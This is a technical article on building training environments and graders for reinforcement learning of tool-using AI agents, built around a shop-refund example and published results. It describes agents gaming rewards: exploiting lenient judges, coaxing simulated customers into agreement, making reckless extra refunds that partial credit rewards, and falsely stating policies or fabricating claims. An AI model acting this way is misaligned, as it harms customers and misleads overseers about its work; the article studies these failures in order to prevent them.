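| Requirement | On a live website | In a simulated application |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | Listings, dates and layouts move, so no two attempts begin alike | Restore the attempt's copy of the database |
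| Enough attempts | Sites slow down or block automated traffic | Run more copies in parallel |
| Trustworthy reward | The database is out of reach, so a second model judges screenshots | Compare the outcome with a reference from the database |
| Stability during a run | Redesigns and new listings change what a task means | Keep the starting data fixed |
| Safe mistakes | A wrong action changes a real account, often for good | Discard the damaged copy |

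In their own tests on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites, their starting model scored 66.5% through a browser service that avoids blocks aimed at data centres and 50.9% without it. On Online-Mind2Web, a similar benchmark, the same model scored 40.5% with the service and 29.5% without it. A training run from a data centre would therefore have penalised the model for many failures it didn't cause.

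Yet Bai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on live sites using WebGym, their collection of about 292,000 tasks on nearly 128,000 websites. Its success rate on websites it had never seen rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. A model judged these results from screenshots, much as it had supplied the reward during training, so part of the rise could come from learning what the judge accepts. The rise is still large enough to show that reinforcement learning on the live web is possible.

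WebGym can train without exact resets because its algorithm raises the probability of the actions in successful attempts and ignores failed ones, so it never compares two attempts that should have started alike. If a site changes or blocks the agent, the attempt is wasted, but the algorithm doesn't make any good actions in it less likely. Most attempts are also at different tasks, so a later change to one page does little harm. Live sites also offer more variety than any team could build by hand. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from training, the best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%.

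The method has drawbacks. Blocking increased as training went on, so the team used GPT-4o to detect blocked pages and kept a list of sites to avoid. Ignoring failures also gives the model no direct signal about what not to do. The main limitation is that WebGym's tasks mostly involve finding and reporting information. Live sites suit this kind of training because an agent can look up the price of a lamp thousands of times on a real shop's website. It can't practise issuing refunds there, so training on work that changes records needs a simulation.

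### A replay test for a buyer

Sellers often describe their environments as deterministic. A buyer can check this without training anything by recording the actions from one attempt and replaying them with no model involved. Any difference in the results must then come from the environment. Even established environments may fail this check. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes examples of mismatched attempts in OSWorld and, in its appendix, attributes them to randomness in the environment.

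1. Choose about 30 tasks that between them use every tool, and record one attempt at each, including all calls, all responses and the final database.
2. Reset the environment, send the same calls in the same order, and compare every response and the final database with the recording. The seller may name fields to ignore, but the list should be short and shouldn't include anything the agent can see.
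3. Repeat this ten times under different conditions: on a second machine, with the host's clock 60 days ahead, with the outside network disconnected, straight after an attempt that deletes everything it can, and alongside as many other attempts as training will run at once.
4. Run the grader several times on each final database and check that the score never changes.
5. Stop a server process halfway through an attempt and check that the system reports the attempt as invalid, not as a score of 0.

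In the lamp shop, a replay with the clock moved forward to May should still find order 1042, show 15 March as the date and give the refund the same number. If it doesn't, the first response that differs usually shows the cause. If the buyer replays 30 tasks ten times each and all 300 replays match, the true mismatch rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% all 300 would match only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

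For applications the agent operates through a screen, the buyer should compare stored data first, then wait for each page to settle before comparing screenshots, because differences such as a blinking cursor don't matter. A perfect result shows only that the environment is repeatable, since a refund tool that always charges the wrong amount would also pass.

### What should still vary

An environment can also be too uniform. If every refund task takes place on 15 March with an eligible lamp, a model can score 1 by always granting the refund. The builder should therefore add a version dated 10 April, in which the agent has to refuse and the grader checks that the `refunds` table is empty. Each version keeps the same date in every attempt, but the agent now has to read the date to decide whether to grant the refund.

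Names, prices, order numbers, the amount of data, the wording of requests and the look of the screens should also vary between tasks but stay the same for all attempts in a group. Pandya and colleagues gave their date-picker environment 100 different front ends, and training on it raised a model's success with unfamiliar kinds of date picker from 34.0% to 54.0%.

Errors and delays should vary too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mock websites leave out network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. These omissions could affect a model's habits as well as its resilience. During training, their smaller model went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, often acting several times before looking at the screen again. It mostly combined steps with predictable results, such as typing and then pressing a key. More steps are predictable on a mock site that always responds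 at once than on a slow real one, so a model trained on the mock site might learn to act before the page has responded.

The stored random seed that makes planned errors repeatable can also set each task's date and records. It is better to compute each fault from the seed, the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called that tool than to draw one random number per call. With per-call draws, one extra read shifts every later fault, so attempts in the same group face different conditions. For example, the first call to `create_refund` might always time out after saving. Every attempt that reaches that call then meets the same problem, and the agent has to check the order before trying again. Planned delays can advance the simulated clock, so the run doesn't have to wait in real time.

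The environment should log planned faults separately from real ones, because otherwise the rule for invalid attempts might discard attempts meant to teach recovery. The log also has to record which faults actually occurred. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents with planned faults in tool calls and found that 55 of 450 runs received none, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. The faults cut the task-completion score by 60% across all runs and by 67% when those 55 were excluded.

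## Using a language model to play the tools or the user

The lamp shop can pass a replay test because code computes every answer. A builder can instead have a language model write the answers. The model reads a description of each tool, such as `get_order` or `create_refund`, and writes a plausible reply when the agent calls it. A second model can play Dana and answer the agent's questions.

The usual reason for simulating tools is to avoid engineering work. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that writing code for a wide range of applications and filling each one with believable records takes too much engineering. That argument is weaker now that Agent World Model generates code-backed environments for about 57 cents each, though with bugs. Simulated tools also cost money every time the agent uses them. Wang, Xu and colleagues run 1,024 environments in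 each training step, and a strong agent needed 8.5 steps per task on average. With simulated tools, that would be about 8,700 extra model calls per training step. Simulation makes more sense when the software is closed and nobody can copy its behaviour, or when code can't easily compute a reply, such as a colleague's answer to an email.

### What the simulating model receives

Lee and colleagues' pipeline, SimSAT, shows what a careful simulator needs. For each call, the model simulating the tool receives the tool's description, the arguments, the agent's task, the earlier calls and replies in the same application, the user's name and contact details, and the current date and time. Ordinary code first rejects calls with missing or badly typed arguments. After the model writes a reply, code checks its format, and a model checks that it makes sense and agrees with the history. If a reply keeps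 failing these checks, the attempt ends.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to remove everything over $20 from a food-delivery cart. The simulator invents a cart with five items when the agent first opens it. The agent removes a steak and a salmon dish, and the cart then shows the other three. The total also falls correctly, from $126.00 to $94.54 and then to $67.96, given a fixed delivery fee and 8.5% tax.

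The simulator makes up the cart's contents only when the agent looks at it. Because the simulator can read the task, it can make sure that something in the cart costs more than $20, so the builder doesn't have to prepare starting data. But there is no database to inspect afterwards, so a model has to judge success from the record of the attempt. SimSAT judges each attempt three times and keeps it if most verdicts are positive. Leaving out the history of other applications saves time, but it means a simulated inbox can't reflect a payment the agent has just made in a simulated bank.

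### Simia's two uses of a simulator

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used simulation both for demonstrations and for reinforcement learning. Its system, Simia, starts from existing attempts, including about 5,000 that resemble τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. A model first removes incomplete or illogical attempts. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives the tool descriptions, the policy, the required format and one example, and writes an entire new attempt in a single response, including the customer's messages and the tools' replies. Simple rules repair broken syntax and discard attempts that call nonexistent tools. This expanded the 5,000 attempts to 90,000.

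For reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own calls and o4-mini writes the software's replies. At the end, o4-mini also scores the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Because the same model does both, if it loses track of a refund while simulating the software, it may also misjudge the attempt.

The table shows average success rates on τ²-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, and OfficeBench, which tests work across several office applications.

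| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on the original examples | Trained on simulated demonstrations | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench | 23.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-bench | 14.7% | 30.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2% | 25.9% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

Both benchmarks run real code, so what the models learned from simulated replies carried over to working tools. Most of the gain came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning added between 1.7 and 7 points. But the original examples already came from the same kinds of airline, shop and office tasks. Simia is therefore good evidence that a simulator can generate more examples of tasks somebody has already built, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model new ones.

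### The refund that came back

Suppose the agent opens refund 7 for Dana's mugs by mistake and then corrects itself:

1. `cancel_refund(refund_id=7)` returns a confirmation that refund 7 no longer exists.
2. `create_refund(order_id=1042, item_id=2, quantity=1)` returns refund 8, for the lamp.
3. `get_order(order_id=1042)` returns the order with refunds 7 and 8 both pending.

A database would have deleted the row for refund 7, so no later call could find it. The simulator stores no rows, so it generates a plausible order on each call and has to account for a cancellation that appears only in a growing history. The agent might now cancel refund 7 again, or tell Dana that she will get money back for the mugs. Other attempts in the same group may never run into this error.

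### How accuracy falls as more of the state changes

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well models predict what a single tool call does. They took 400 calls from 167 of the code-backed environments that Song and colleagues' EnvScaler had generated. Each model received the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. Running the code supplied the right answers. These are the results for seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning:

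| Changes the call makes | Predictions with the correct final state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 | 6–50% |

Dana's refund adds one row. In a fuller shop, the same call might also update the stock count, the customer's balance, a log and a timestamp, making five changes in total, and almost no predictions were right for calls with five changes. Accuracy was somewhat higher at seven changes, largely because of repetitive changes such as blocking seven consecutive dates in a rental calendar. A larger set with 100 calls at each level showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 53–81% at one change, 1–6% at five and 6–24% at seven. Extended reasoning helped some models but left all of them below 25% on calls that change anything.

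The scoring is stricter than training requires. For example, one call that verifies a passcode records the time to a fraction of a second, which no model could guess. Values that exist only once the code runs appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. A simulator used for training also doesn't have to match a particular program, as long as it stays consistent with itself. It can invent a log number, for instance, if it keeps that number the same.

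On the other hand, the models could see the full state and the code, which the simulators in SimSAT and Simia cannot. Some of their answers were wrong by any standard. Three models rejected valid wildlife sightings, claiming that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a builder should measure that before relying on it.

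The wrong states are also hard to spot. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but predicted the right state only 2% of the time. The agent sees only the reply, so nothing looks wrong until a later call depends on one of the missing changes.

### Documentation is a poor guide to behaviour

A simulator can be consistent and still behave unlike the real tool. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar platform. They took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed, and recreated the data each call had found. They then checked whether simulated tools succeeded and failed on the same calls.

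Tools simulated from documentation alone matched the real outcome 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because of made-up restrictions, and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The team's own version matched it 94% of the time. To build it, people first wrote valid calls and ran them on the real service with test accounts. A model then altered these calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field or exceeding a limit. Finally, a model wrote Python code that reproduced the recorded behaviour.

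Fifty calls to one product is a small sample, but a 36-point gap is too large to be luck. The gap mainly shows the value of recordings, since only the better version was given recordings of the real service's responses. A builder who can get a test account should spend a day recording calls, especially failing ones, before choosing between code and a simulator.

### Caching, replay and smaller simulators

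A simulator can also give different replies to the same call. Li and colleagues ran o4-mini at a temperature of 1.0, so two attempts that made identical calls could receive different orders. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this variation with a cache. For each task, the paper's system, SynthAgent, stores every call and its reply, keyed by the tool's name and arguments. If the cache contains an equivalent call, the simulator repeats the stored reply. Otherwise, it writes a new reply and adds it to the cache. After training, the cache has about 30 entries per task, which is small enough to fit in the simulator's prompt.

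This works well for a product catalogue but badly for anything the agent can change. As Lee and colleagues point out, a repeated read gets the old answer even if the agent has changed the record in between. If `get_order` showed no refunds the first time, it will still show none after the agent issues one. Sharing the store between attempts could also show an agent a refund it never issued, if the attempt that first read the order had already issued one. A builder could fix both errors by adding the list of changes made so far to the key, so that attempts share an answer only if they have made the same changes. The simulator would then have to write more new answers, and each could still be wrong.

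*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles tools differently depending on whether they can change anything. Of the 2,042 tools it collected from real services, only 453 (22%) create, modify or delete something. The services that contain these tools get a database and running code. For tools that read stored data, such as one that lists files, it takes the starting state from recorded results. For tools with no state of their own, such as web search, it replays the recorded answer.

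Replay takes few resources and is realistic, but it covers only calls that have already been recorded. That coverage is enough when the builder creates tasks from recorded sequences, as ToolSpace does. An agent that explores freely during reinforcement learning will soon search for a phrase that isn't in the recordings, and the builder must then make a live call, simulate a reply or return "no results".

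The remaining option is to train a model specifically for simulation. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded calls, and it predicted the right state in 45.3% of their tests, compared with 42.3% for the best large model. It did best on calls with one to four changes, where its accuracy ranged from 36% to 80%, but fell to 2% on calls with five. When the team used it in EnvScaler's generation pipeline, 204 environments passed the quality check instead of 191, and costs fell by more than 90%. The extra 13 aren't necessarily better environments because, as the paper acknowledges, the check resembles the small model's training data.

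Simulators' shortcomings don't seem to come from being too small. Lyu and colleagues trained agents with a 30-billion-parameter simulator and with one of 235 billion, and the larger simulator gave no better results.

### Whether agents learn as much from simulated tools

Szot and colleagues compared their code-backed pipeline, SynthAPI, with SimSAT on AppWorld's challenge set. Both train models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts.

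| Training data | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% |
| SynthAPI, 32,768 tasks | 45.0% | 56.2% |
| SimSAT, about 13,500 attempts | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| SynthAPI, full dataset | 66.4% | 77.0% |

The full SynthAPI dataset beat SimSAT by 7.6 and 11.6 points, but this can't show that code teaches better than simulation, because SynthAPI also used far more data. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks, about 34 times the number of attempts in SimSAT, and trained on the full dataset four times. With 32,768 tasks, still more than twice SimSAT's total, SynthAPI scored 13.8 and 9.2 points lower than SimSAT, so at similar amounts of data the simulator may even do better on AppWorld. The two projects also imitated different versions of the GLM model, and SimSAT's tasks involve up to three applications, as AppWorld's often do, while each SynthAPI task uses one.

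Simulated data varies widely in quality. In the same comparison, training on ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, two earlier datasets with simulated replies, lowered the 9B model's score substantially, to 12.4% and 15.7%. SimSAT probably does better because its tasks are long and mix reading records with changing them.

Dong and colleagues found evidence against simulation when they tested several 8-billion-parameter models trained on generated environments. One model, trained with simulated tools and credited to Li and colleagues' paper, scored 20.5% on a function-calling benchmark, while the model it was built from scored 42.8%. Agent World Model's version, trained with running code, scored 42.0%. The two trained models also learned from different tasks, so the simulator may not have caused the drop. Training heavily on airline and shop conversations could have made the first model worse at other tasks.

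Simulation is easier to justify for demonstrations than for reinforcement learning. A builder can throw away bad demonstrations before training, and Li and colleagues train only on the agent's own text, so the model never learns to reproduce the simulator's replies. A slightly wrong reply does little damage if the agent reacted to it sensibly. In reinforcement learning, the same reply can cause a good attempt to be scored as a failure, and the model learns from that score. Wang, Xu and colleagues chose code over a simulator for their reinforcement learning partly because simulators invent state changes.

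### A model in the customer's chair

It is harder to avoid using a language model to play the user, because the user has to answer questions like "which lamp do you mean?" in ordinary language, which a database can't do. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The customer can also have tools that change the environment, so a telecoms agent may have to talk the customer through fixing their own phone. Code then checks whether the environment's final state is correct.

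Lyu and colleagues used the same idea in training and found that it made a large difference. A model writes a detailed task and then removes much of the detail. The agent might hear only that an online checkout is failing, while the simulated user knows that a new version has just gone live and the server has run out of memory. The agent learns this only if it asks. The table shows the average success rate across τ²-bench's airline, telecoms and shop tasks for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

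| Training data | τ²-bench average |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 28.8% |
| The same, plus tool tasks with all the details given | 28.7% |
| The same, plus tool tasks with details held by the user | 43.3% |

Training on the tool tasks didn't help until the agent had to ask questions, which supports the earlier worry about training only on fully specified goals. However, τ²-bench tasks are also conversations with a simulated customer, so we would expect the benefit to appear there.

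Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, while Lyu and colleagues used Kimi-K2. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 16.0% on airline tasks and 31.6% on shop tasks with GPT-4.1, and 15.0% and 32.5% with Kimi-K2. These similar scores suggest that swapping one model for the other makes little difference, at least for a weak agent, but both models could still behave unlike people.

The gains in the table were measured with simulated customers, and they could be smaller with real ones. Lyu and colleagues describe their simulated user's job as mostly simple, formatted question answering that doesn't need a powerful model. Conversations with real customers are rarely that simple. Dana might give the wrong order number, answer one question out of three, or decide halfway through that she would rather have a replacement. A model answering from a tidy private note is unlikely to do any of this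 unless the note includes instructions to do so.

A builder can measure the gap between simulated and human customers by having people play some of the customers, with the same private instructions and the same agent. Thirty tasks would be enough for a first look. The builder can then compare pass rates, the number of messages, and how often the customer volunteers something the agent should have asked for. A simulated customer who volunteers too much makes tasks easier, and the builder can't identify that cause from the pass rate alone.

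### How the customer's mistake becomes the agent's grade

Suppose Dana's private instructions say she wants a refund for the lamp and will keep the mugs. The agent asks, "Do you want to return the whole order?" and the model playing Dana says yes. The agent refunds all $96. The grader checks for a single refund of $60 and gives a score of 0, although the agent asked the right question and did what the customer said.

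If the simulated customer makes a mistake like this in 5% of attempts, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). The mistake affects the group in the same way as a server crash scored as 0, but a crash leaves an error in the log, and this attempt looks like an ordinary failure. Training on it makes the agent a little less likely to ask the question that would have protected a real customer.

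The simulated customer's mistakes can also help the agent. If Dana mentions order 1042 before anyone asks, an agent that never checks which lamp she means will pass. Over thousands of attempts, the agent may find phrases that make the simulated customer agree to almost anything. A grader that reads the database will catch some of this, but one that only checks whether the customer seemed satisfied will reward it.

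Better private instructions prevent some of these errors. Dana's instructions should cover how to respond if the agent offers to refund everything, and which facts to hold back until asked. If the customer can act as well as talk, code should carry out those actions, so that a phone setting changes when the customer says it has. After each attempt, a separate model can compare the customer's statements with the private instructions, and the training program can treat the attempt as invalid if they conflict. That checker will make mistakes too, so someone should read samples of both the attempts it rejects and those it accepts.

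## Writing the grader that decides the reward

So far, the grader for Dana's refund has been a single sentence that requires one new refund of $60 and no other changes. To turn that sentence into a program, the builder has to decide what counts as a correct result, which extra changes are harmless, and how much to leave to judgement. The table goes from checks that code can run alone to methods that rely on a model's or an expert's judgement.

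| Method | What decides the score | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The agent's answer equals a stored one | Rejects "60 dollars" because the stored answer is "$60" |
| Unit tests | The agent's program gives the expected outputs for chosen inputs | Accepts refund code that breaks on an input nobody tested |
| Final-state comparison | Chosen fields hold the expected values at the end | Accepts an attempt that also changes Dana's email address |
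| State difference | Every change is on a list of required or allowed changes | Rejects a harmless change that the builder forgot to allow |
| Checklist or rubric | A model answers set questions about the work | Accepts a confident claim that is false |
| Expert comparison | A specialist picks the better of two pieces of work | Gives a different result with a different specialist |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of grader errors. Exact-answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they recognised only 86–93% of correct answers on average, and 35–58% on general science questions. Results also depend heavily on settings, as four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten correct answers. One checker also accepted answers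 that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, which would be a serious fault in checking order numbers.

Unit tests tend instead to accept wrong answers, because they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Model judges also tend to err towards accepting. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some model judges err towards rejecting, including a specialised one that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

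### The lamp refund in a few lines

Suppose a fuller version of the shop also records which card receives each refund, whether an item has come back, and how many lamps are in stock. A strict check of the state difference could look like this:

```python
required = {
    "refunds, new row": {"item_id": 2, "quantity": 1, "amount": 60, "card": "original"},
    "order_items, row 2": {"status": "returned"},
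    "stock, lamp": {"count": +1},
}
changes = difference(start, end, ignore=["refunds.id", "refunds.created_at"])
score = 1 if changes == required else 0
```

The last line forbids every change that isn't in `required`. Suppose an agent does everything correctly and also adds a note to the order saying that the lamp flickers, as a careful colleague might. This fourth change makes the attempt score 0, so training discourages leaving notes. The stock rule is also questionable, because a flickering lamp shouldn't go back on the shelf, but an agent that records it as damaged instead of adding it to the stock scores 0.

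A looser check might look only for a $60 refund for item 2 on the original card. An agent that refunds the whole order, one item at a time, would pass this check and score 1, even though it also refunds $36 for the mugs Dana is keeping.

The builder can avoid both errors by adding a list of allowed changes, such as a note on order 1042, and failing any attempt that makes a change on neither list. Forbidding all other changes is safer than listing harmful ones, because nobody can think of every harmful one in advance. The grader will wrongly reject some attempts until the list of allowed changes is complete.

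Comparing the final state with the starting state also helps the grader detect an agent that did nothing. If a colleague had refunded the lamp before the attempt began, a grader that checked only the final state would find the expected row and reward an idle agent.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler safeguard in a customer-support environment at Uber. The grader lists values that certain fields must not take and compares the number of records at the start and end. Counting records catches fewer side effects than a full state difference, because it detects an unwanted refund, which adds a record, but not an overwrite of Dana's email address.

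Checks on the shop's records also miss what the agent says. An agent can issue the right refund and then falsely tell Dana that the shop refunds anything within 60 days. Arora and colleagues report that when the reward depended only on the outcome, about 40% of rewarded attempts misrepresented a constraint and 3.8% contained fabrications. They don't show the analysis behind these figures, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Their grader compares factual claims in the agent's message with what its tools returned.

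How the agent reaches the final state can matter too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's graders can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. If an agent deletes order 1042 and recreates it exactly, comparing the state before and after shows no change. To catch such actions, a builder can have the application log deletions and sent messages as part of its state.

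### What a small error rate does to the reward

Suppose only 1% of attempts at a task succeed, and the grader accepts every success but also 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 9,900 fail, and the grader accepts 198 of the failures. It therefore rewards 298 attempts, of which only 34% succeeded.

If p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the grader accepts, the share of rewards that go to true successes is p / (p + f(1 − p)).

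| True success rate | Earned rewards if the grader accepts 2% of failures | Earned rewards if it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 5% | 72% | 98% |
| 25% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |

The same grader can therefore be good enough for easy tasks but poor for hard ones. How much this harms reinforcement learning depends on whether the false acceptances share a cause.

If the grader wrongly accepts a random 2% of failures, a success has an expected reward of 1 and a failure has an expected reward of 0.02. The difference is still 0.98 after subtracting the group's average, so the learning signal is barely weaker. The undeserved rewards are also spread over many different mistakes, so no single mistake is reinforced much. In general, the difference in expected reward is J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model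 improves when J is above zero, stays the same at zero and gets worse below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors reproduced the boundary at zero.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the formula isn't a guarantee. At the same value of J, false acceptances did somewhat more harm than false rejections.

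Errors with a common cause are much more dangerous. If the 2% are all attempts that refund the whole order, training makes that behaviour more likely and the error rate rises. In a controlled arithmetic test, a model trained with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" had 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. A builder therefore needs to know what the falsely accepted attempts have in common as well as how many there are.

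Random grading errors do more harm when the builder uses the grader to select demonstrations. Imitation training doesn't subtract a group average, so about two-thirds of the accepted examples from the hard task above would teach the model to copy a failure.

### Three ways to combine code and a model

In Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues give the grading model a very small role. When they create a task, a query on the starting database produces a reference, which is either the correct answer or the expected change. After the attempt, a program lists the differences between the original database and the agent's copy. The grading model then receives the goal, the reference, and either that list or the agent's answer, and returns 1 or 0 with a short reason. If a task requires both an answer and a change, the model judges each one and the lower score counts.

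The model is useful here because a correct result isn't always identical to the stored one. An answer of $288, for example, should match a stored value of $287.62. The model doesn't receive the screenshots, the record of the attempt or the agent's account of it, so a false claim of success can't affect how it grades a database change. Pandya and colleagues argue that such a narrow comparison is reliable, which is plausible, but they don't report the model's error rate.

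Their instructions also tell the model to accept extra changes, such as an agent starring an email while marking it as read. In the lamp shop, the same rule would accept a refund for the mugs. A builder could fix this by having code reject forbidden changes before the model makes its comparison. The instructions are also unclear about half-finished work. They define a score of 1 as all required changes being present, and 0 as none being present or the changes being completely wrong.

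Agent World Model gives its judge much more information. For each task, Wang, Xu and colleagues have a model write a Python function and a description of success and failure in advance. After the attempt, the function compares the database with its state before the attempt and reports the changed records and other evidence. GPT-5 reads this report and the full record of the attempt, then chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. Completed earns a reward of 1, partially completed earns 0.1, and either kind of error earns 0. A good attempt that runs into a bug in the environment can therefore still count against the agent, whereas Pu and colleagues would exclude it.

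The team trained models of three sizes with this grader, with a judge that read only the record of the attempt, and with code alone. The table shows success rates on BFCLv3, a function-calling benchmark, and on τ²-bench.

| Model and benchmark | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with the code's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCLv3 | 51.9% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| 8B, BFCLv3 | 55.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
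| 14B, BFCLv3 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4B, τ²-bench | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8B, τ²-bench | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14B, τ²-bench | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The combined grader beat the code-only grader by 5 to 9 points on BFCLv3 and by 4 to 10 on τ²-bench. It also did better on a third benchmark, though by less than a point for the smallest model. The gap could be smaller in a well-tested application, because these environments contain many bugs and a rigid check is least reliable when the software is faulty. The code-only grader also gave no partial credit, which could account for some of the difference.

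Two of the paper's cases show what each source of evidence adds. In one, an agent accidentally created a duplicate event and added a session to it instead of the original. The calls that added the session succeeded, so the record looked fine, but the code showed that the original event hadn't changed. In the other, the agent had to create a routine, and the database showed no change. The judge accepted the attempt because the record suggested that the request had already taken effect. That may have been right, but a judge this lenient could also accept an attempt in which the agent did nothing.

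When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its verdicts were correct. Using GPT-5 as the judge during training added about $1.80 to the cost of each training step of up to 1,024 attempts.

In CUA-Gym, models write the grader in advance, and only code runs during training:

1. A coordinating agent starts two virtual machines.
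2. One agent writes and runs a script that creates the starting state on the first machine, and another that creates the finished result, or goal state, on the second.
3. A second agent writes the grader. It can read the task and inspect both states, but it can't access the first agent's scripts or working folder.
4. The coordinator accepts the task if both scripts run, the grader gives the starting state 0 and the goal state 1, and a scan finds no forbidden shortcuts. Examples of these are a function that always returns success and points for a file merely existing.
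5. If any condition fails, the second agent writes feedback and the pair try again, for up to five rounds.

The separation matters because an agent that did both jobs would tend to check how it had built the goal state instead of whether the task was complete. If its script created Dana's refund with the comment "faulty item", a grader copied from that script might require the same comment and reject a correct refund without it. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the second agent as working from the task alone, but the paper's access table shows that it can read both states, so it can still tailor the grader too closely to one version of the result.

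The two states are also a weak test of the grader. The loose lamp check from earlier would pass this test, because the starting state has no refund and the goal state has one for $60. CUA-Gym therefore adds a final filter. Models from different families vote on each task, and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it. A vision model judges the final screenshots, and if its verdicts differ too much from the grader's scores, the task goes back for repair. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks, and the attempts removed another 1,278 that were either unsolvable or trivial for Sonnet.

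The lamp shop needs none of this, since a few lines of code can check the refund. A model is worth adding when the required result includes free text, such as the message to Dana, or when there are too many tasks for people to write the checks.

### Partial credit and rewards for each step

Partial credit can give the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose one of eight attempts refunds the lamp and marks it as returned but forgets to update the stock, while the other seven do nothing. An all-or-nothing grader gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing. If each of the three required changes is worth a third of a point, the best attempt scores 0.67 and the group averages 0.08, so the best attempt has an advantage of +0.58.

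Mehta and colleagues used this kind of reward in their simulated support desk. Experts wrote criteria for each task, a model checked the agent's final response against them, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The team counted a task as passed only if the response met every criterion. Training with this partial credit, once on each of 1,000 tasks, raised the pass rate on separate test tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%.

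Partial credit can also favour a reckless agent. Suppose the lamp grader gives a quarter of a point for each of the three required changes and another quarter for changing nothing else. An agent that always refunds the whole order makes all three changes and scores 0.75. A careful agent that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. The builder can prevent this by giving 0 to any attempt with a forbidden change and no points just for avoiding one. The reckless agent then scores 0 and the careful one averages 0.60. Agent World Model's small reward of 0.1 for partial success also limits the problem.

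A builder can also reward individual steps. Pandya and colleagues note that a final score gives only one bit of information about an attempt of 50 turns. In their reinforcement learning run, a second model looked at the screenshots and gave each turn a 1 if the action had an effect that the next turn built on, or a 0 for errors, repeated actions, aimless scrolling or stopping too early. Each turn's reward was this score plus the attempt's final score, and the training program compared all turns from all attempts at the same task.

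With equal weights, a useful turn in a failed attempt earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a wasted turn in a successful one (1 + 0). The team therefore added three safeguards:

- If the outcome is wrong, the last turn gets no step reward, so the agent can't profit from stopping at a guess.
- Ending an attempt with the wrong outcome costs an additional 0.1.
- Step rewards apply only during training, so the test score depends entirely on the outcome.

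The score on 125 test tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. Pandya and colleagues didn't run a version without step rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from those rewards.

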